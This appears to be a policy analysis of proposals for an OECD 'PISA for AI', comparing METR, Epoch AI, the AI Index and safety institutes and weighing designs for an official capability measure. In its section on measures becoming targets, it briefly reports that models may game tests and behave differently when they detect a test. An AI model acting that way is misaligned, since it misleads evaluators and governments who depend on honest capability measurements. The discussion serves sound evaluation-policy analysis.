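The new tasks were necessary because models had nearly saturated the old ones. METR had already raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Soon afterwards, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, METR researcher Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on the January set were unreliable.

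METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

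Equal ratios of human time may also reflect unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This weakens the case for treating the doubling time as a constant speed, especially over the period when models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

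METR's tasks have clear goals and a computer can usually mark them, whereas many jobs depend on other people and on less definite standards. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that AI can take over any three-day piece of work. In November METR also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

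Data from the companies suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from another index, without direct METR measurements for the same models, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the direction fits METR's finding that AI does worse on messier tasks.

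METR relies on donations, and AI companies give it free access to models. It publishes results for public models when it has an estimate it can defend, but it has limited staff and skips some important releases.

### Epoch AI and the AI Index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the same models take several benchmarks, Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is and place all the models on one scale, somewhat as PISA does with students. It updates the index as new results arrive. Epoch's funding comes from grants, donations and commissions, including one from OpenAI for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

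Models that rank high on Epoch's index don't necessarily do good office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The test was small and covered only one employer, but any manager would understand its human baseline.

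Stanford University's AI Index is an annual collection of other people's data on AI, including benchmark results, investment and public opinion. It has for years plotted some benchmark scores against human baselines, so the OECD goes too far when it criticises the Index, along with the benchmark organisation MLCommons, for reporting capabilities without any comparison to human abilities. But a baseline for one benchmark is much narrower than a rating of, say, human language ability, which the Index doesn't attempt.

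### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

The OECD itself has needed these other measures. In a February 2026 OECD working paper, Hobbs and colleagues set out four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities. They describe the scenarios using levels on the OECD's nine scales, but for the rate of progress on software tasks they extend METR's 2025 estimates to 2030.

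In the OECD's lowest scenario, "Progress Stalls", AI levels off at twice its 2025 time horizon, which would be 4 hours for software tasks in 2030. METR's November 2026 figure of up to 27 hours is nearly seven times as long, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is a closer comparison, since it uses an expanded version of the original tasks. It dates from the same month as the OECD paper, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours, so the scenario was out of date for software almost as soon as the OECD published it.

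The projection in "Progress Slows" may also be too low. It has AI completing 2-day software tasks in 2030. AI has already passed that level if a day means eight working hours, and is more than halfway there if a day means 24 hours.

These results don't rule out slow progress in other areas. "Progress Stalls" also puts tasks with a simulated robotic arm at 3 minutes, and METR's software tasks don't test those. But even for software, the OECD's levels didn't show that AI had overtaken the lowest scenario, and readers needed METR's figures to see it. The paper considers evidence up to October 2025, but it starts from the late-2024 ratings and treats them as the position in 2025.

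The table compares the OECD indicators with the alternatives.

| Source | What it measures | How often | Access to models | Human baseline | Who pays | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | Nine broad human abilities | Once, for November 2024 | None; relies on published results and experts | Average people or experts, depending on the scale | Governments | Recent models; speed of progress |
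| AISI | Security-related abilities and safeguards | Throughout the year; one overview so far | Some models before release | Apprentices to experts; scientists with PhDs | UK government | Most ordinary and physical work |
| CAISI | Mainly security-related abilities | Irregularly | Some models before release | Varies by test | US government | A regular public series |
| International AI Safety Report | Existing evidence on capabilities and risks | Annually, with updates | None | Taken from other studies | UK government and Mila supply the secretariat | Tests of its own |
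| AI companies | Their own models and how people use them | With each major release | Full | Varies by test | The companies | Neutrality; evidence they keep secret |
| METR | Length of tasks, mainly in software | Several times a year | Public models; some before release | Skilled professionals new to the project | Donors; companies give free access | Most work outside software |
| Epoch AI | Combined benchmark scores; its own tests | Continuously | Mostly public models | Varies; its own staff for office tasks | Grants, donations and commissions | Most social and physical abilities |
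| AI Index | Other people's benchmark results and data | Annually | None | Available for some benchmarks | Stanford and outside supporters | Tests of its own; ratings of broad abilities |

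## What are the arguments for and against an official standing measure?

AI companies and donor-funded groups already publish plenty of test results, but they choose what to test and how to present the results. Supporters of an official measure mainly argue that governments should make those choices. Critics doubt that an official measure could stay accurate and keep up with AI, and some worry about the power it would give the OECD.

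### The case for public measurement

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI. In it, Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that AI kept surprising governments, which relied on slow, ad hoc meetings of experts. If governments measured AI themselves, they wrote, the results would fit policy needs and civil servants would learn to analyse the technology. Otherwise, the private sector would probably fund measurement that served "narrow commercial interests".

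Face recognition shows what a public body can do. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The project had built on an earlier dataset from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST then tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis in 2019. But recognising faces is a narrow ability with clear right answers, unlike creativity or social interaction.

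The prediction about commercial interests has only partly come true. Evaluators depend on companies for access and some of their income, but Epoch AI still reported that no leading model met its standard for an employee. Governments have also set up safety institutes, so the remaining gap in official measurement is mostly in ordinary skills.

*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares AI monitoring with inflation statistics, which turn thousands of prices into one figure that guides policy. It argues that government is well placed to require disclosure from companies, receive commercially sensitive data and compare countries. It warns against relying only on outside providers, since developers may withhold important information. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or how it built the training data. This is a good argument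 for a national agency with legal powers, but a weaker one for the OECD, which can't compel companies to disclose information.

The OECD calls itself "uniquely positioned" for this work because it is an intergovernmental organisation that answers to the public and has long compared people's skills across countries. That experience is relevant because good human baselines are hard to produce. But answering to governments doesn't guarantee neutrality, since many of them want their own AI industries to look strong.

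A public body could also test skills that companies have little reason to test, as when a chatbot company has little reason to find out whether robots can lay tiles. Whittlestone and Clark suggested public competitions for industrial robots, and the OECD wants its future testing programme to cover capability levels that have no adequate tests. The OECD's current indicators rely on published evidence, so they are weakest on these skills.

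Schools and labour ministries would benefit most from a stable measure that non-specialists can read. A retraining programme may take years to plan and run, and officials can't judge whether it still makes sense if the scale changes every few months. The teachers' union federation Education International makes a similar point in *What you need to know about PISA 2025*, saying that PISA's regular surveys let countries track their progress. The OECD describes its levels in plain language, so a minister can read them without interpreting a benchmark score. But the OECD has published only one set of ratings, so nobody yet knows whether it can keep the scales stable.

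In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a personal opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, Tiedrich (2026) argues that better evaluation would help people judge when to rely on AI and let policymakers decide faster and with more confidence. According to Analysis Group (2026), the roadmap includes testing AI applications throughout their life cycles and tailoring evaluations to different users. A single official scale can do little of this. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic system, for example, needs to know how well the system performs on its own patients, which a measure of general AI capability would not show.

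It is also uncertain how much governments would act on the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI has passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. The paper recommends indicators chosen to inform decisions, such as the share of AI research done by AI, over lists of cognitive abilities. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, add that governments can make society more resilient without waiting for better evidence. An official measure could still improve governments' decisions.

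### When a measure becomes a target

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI tests lose their value once developers optimise for them. They compare this with schools that "teach to the test" at the expense of critical thinking. The problem may be worse for AI, because a school has to study the exam and redesign its lessons, whereas test results can feed into a model's training without anyone working out how to game the test. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions only under test conditions.

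PISA is partly protected from gaming because its pupils have little at stake. The OECD notes that they don't revise for the test and that it doesn't affect their grades. AI companies would have a lot at stake in an official rating, particularly if governments used it to decide what to buy or regulate.

Gasser and colleagues recommend that evaluators use multiple measures, each covering one aspect of performance, because a single score hides trade-offs. They also want independent reviewers to check regularly whether a test still measures what its designers intended, and evaluators with different incentives to work alongside one another. Every major test, they argue, should expire on a set date unless someone revalidates it. The OECD's nine separate scales already meet the first recommendation, but its ratings have no expiry dates. With a two-year limit, those for November 2024 would have lapsed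 last month.

Keeping the questions secret would help, but Gasser and colleagues consider this only a partial fix. A company that runs a model on its own servers could sign a contract not to store or train on the questions, but testers can't easily check that it complies. The safest course is to use each question only once on these models. Testers can run downloadable models on their own machines, where the questions stay private.

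PISA compares rounds by repeating some questions, which an AI test couldn't do if it used each question only once. Testers could instead keep an old model and give it the new test. If a model from 2026 scores 60% on that year's questions and 45% on the 2027 set, the new set is harder, and statisticians can adjust for the difference. PISA can't do this because the 15-year-olds it tested in 2015 are now adults. But the old models would have to be good enough to answer some of the new questions, and small errors would build up over many rounds. The method would also require a steady supply of new questions, which is expensive.

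Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a company from training its model on similar tasks. Such training makes scores misleading only if the model gets better at the test format without getting better at the underlying skill. Evaluators can detect this by checking whether higher scores go with better results in real workplaces. The current indicators have no test questions of their own for companies to target, but they draw on public benchmarks, so any distortions in those results affect them too.

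### Speed and duplication

A standing measure on PISA's traditional three-year cycle would be far too slow. METR's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace it would grow about a thousandfold between rounds. Even an annual official rating could be badly out of date for software by the time governments approved it.

The OECD plans to address this with regular updates and monthly expert surveys, which should also show when researchers start work on problems that used to be too hard. This early warning would help schools, which take years to change a curriculum. Monthly surveys would be fast enough, but the OECD has not yet published any, and the experts in its earlier studies often disagreed. Surveys may therefore be better for detecting changes than for determining which level AI has reached.

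Critics can also object that the OECD would duplicate the safety institutes' work. The usual reply is that the institutes assess whether AI is dangerous, while the OECD assesses which human skills it can match. This is broadly right, since a test of whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon measures little of the skill needed for nursing or teaching. But the division is becoming less clear. According to AISI, the institutes' network now presents its work as a basis for governments and businesses to assess AI for "a wide spectrum of needs".

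Some duplication would be useful. If the OECD and a safety institute separately tested the same ability and got different results, each would have a reason to look for errors. But it would be wasteful for both to pay for similar test questions or negotiate separately for access to the same models.

### False reassurance

An official rating of 2 or 3 out of 5 could mislead ministers into thinking that serious risks are far off, because AI can be dangerous without reaching level 5 on every scale. For example, a system that can break into a power company's network is a threat even if it can't do simple physical tasks. The OECD invites this misreading of the ratings by suggesting that, while AI falls short of level 5, governments can weigh the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) against empirical evidence instead of conjecture.

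The ratings are also poorly suited to judging danger because they describe what AI does reliably. Reliability is the right standard for an employer, who loses money whenever the system fails, but an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once. For security, governments also need to know what AI can do on its best attempts.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, wrote in *PISA for machine learners* (2021), a short note on his website, "I think OECD will underestimate what AI can do", but he gave no reasons. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support his prediction about the creativity of language models, but they don't show that the OECD underestimated robots or social skills.

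In the OECD's defence, ministers would hear claims about AI even without an official measure, often from people with something to sell. An independent rating could correct both exaggeration and complacency. The OECD also says the scales can help identify levels that raise safety concerns, such as autonomy in warfare or health care, which could be below level 5. The OECD could reduce the risk of false reassurance by dating each rating wherever it appears and reporting AI's best performance next to its reliable performance.

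### Influence over schools

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the project's purpose. In *PISA for Machine Learners* (2021), a post republished by the National Education Policy Center, he argues that the OECD is strengthening its authority to define which skills schools should teach. If schools teach whatever complements AI, students become "human components" valued for how well they fit with machines, and other purposes of education could lose out. Williamson also criticises the project for paying too little attention to the power of the technology companies whose products workers would have to complement.

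PISA's history gives some support to this concern. The test has no legal force, but the OECD says ministers scrutinise the results and newspapers put them on their front pages. Tes reports that the results often shape debates about education policy. The best-known case is Germany, where poor results in the first round caused a "PISA shock" and helped bring about national education standards.

The OECD's plans for 2029 raise a similar issue. Its media and AI literacy test will examine whether students have had opportunities to learn to engage critically with digital and AI tools, so the OECD would then be measuring both AI's abilities and how well schools prepare students for AI. AIhub's *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push* (2025) objects that the public could not give informed comments on the framework before AI was widely accessible, and asks who profits from spreading AI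 in education.

The OECD replies that the indicators only inform debate about the curriculum and do not prescribe value-based decisions. This is only partly reassuring, because PISA doesn't prescribe a curriculum either. A better reply is that PISA gets much of its influence from comparing countries, and a rating of AI doesn't rank countries. But the OECD may extend its measure of occupations' exposure to AI to country-level assessments, according to Digital Watch, which could strengthen Williamson's concern. Governments could limit the OECD's influence by having it publish the ratings without recommendations for schools.

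### China and unreleased models

China is not an OECD member, although its companies make some of the leading models. Outsiders can still test many of them, because anyone can download them, and the British and American institutes have already tested one together. PISA also covers far more countries than the OECD has members. Getting China to accept the results would be harder, because its government has little reason to trust ratings from a body in which it has no vote. The safety institutes' network wouldn't solve this, since China is not a member of that either.

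The omission of unreleased models is a more serious gap for anyone who wants early warning. Whittlestone and Clark proposed testing only what an ordinary customer could buy, partly to avoid demanding companies' secrets. That is enough for most labour policy, because employers can't replace or assist workers with a model they can't use, but it is inadequate for security, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before release.

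Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). But evaluators also need the time and freedom to run their own tests and publish the results.

### Four possible designs

Governments could build an official measure in at least four ways, and could combine them.

| Design | What it would fix | What it would need | What would remain |
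|---|---|---|---|
| Full official test battery | Missing tests, especially of physical and social skills | New questions, robot laboratories, human samples, access to models and far more staff | High cost; risk of slow updates |
| Synthesis of others' results, as now | Results that non-specialists can't interpret | Regular updates and one clear rule for awarding levels | Gaps and distortions in the original tests |
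| Public funding for independent evaluators | Dependence on donors and companies | Long-term grants and rules on conflicts of interest | No common scale unless funders require one |
| Shared yardstick run by the institutes' network | Results that differ because countries test differently | Common tasks, a permanent budget and a mandate to cover ordinary skills | China's absence; members' security priorities |

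The full battery is closest to PISA, and research suggests that part of it is feasible. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, took questions from PISA and four other sources for which they knew how many people had answered correctly. They then had a language model estimate the success rate among the whole world's population, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language. Finally, they turned that rate into a level of difficulty:

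level = −log_B(p)

p is the share of people who would succeed, and B is the factor by which that share falls with each level. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. Unlike the OECD's levels, these have a fixed meaning, and evaluators can apply them to new questions when the old questions saturate.

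Romero and colleagues report low errors when they tested their best estimates on groups with known results. But they used only text questions, so the method doesn't yet cover vision or robots. It also uses AI to estimate how people would perform, and an official body would need to check those estimates against large human samples. Those checks would be expensive, though probably less so than building tests of physical skills from scratch.

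A synthesis is much cheaper, and the OECD already has the scales and a network of experts. But a synthesis can't produce evidence that nobody has collected, so it will remain weak wherever tests are missing. Its quality also depends on how quickly the team can review new results.

Grants to independent evaluators would preserve their speed, which is their main advantage over the OECD. Whittlestone and Clark favoured a mixed arrangement in which governments set the goals and keep the core data, while outside groups do part of the work. Governments could then fund tests of care work or repairs, which donors worried about AI risk are unlikely to prioritise. The evaluators would need protection from political pressure, such as multi-year grants and a guaranteed right to publish.

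The institutes' network has the technical staff and, in some cases, access to models before release. Its July 2026 guidance aims to make evaluations more comparable, but the members would still have to agree on common tasks. They could start from two members' papers. AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends openness about methods while withholding sensitive test data, which would suit a bank of secret questions. The French institute advises evaluators to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. A labour ministry could do this more easily for a test of clerical work, which could inform retraining, than for a test of AI's general creativity.

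### Who has taken a position?

No national government or leading AI company, nor METR, Epoch AI or AISI, appears to have made a public statement for or against an OECD "PISA for AI" in 2026. The European Union helped pay for the OECD's technical report, but the report states that its views are not the EU's official opinion. The OECD team has also looked for partners on a European Commission platform, which is not an endorsement either.

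Google DeepMind researchers published their own cognitive framework for measuring progress towards AGI in March 2026. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) cites it alongside the OECD's indicators. The company therefore seems to see value in comparing AI with human abilities, but it might not accept the OECD's assessments.
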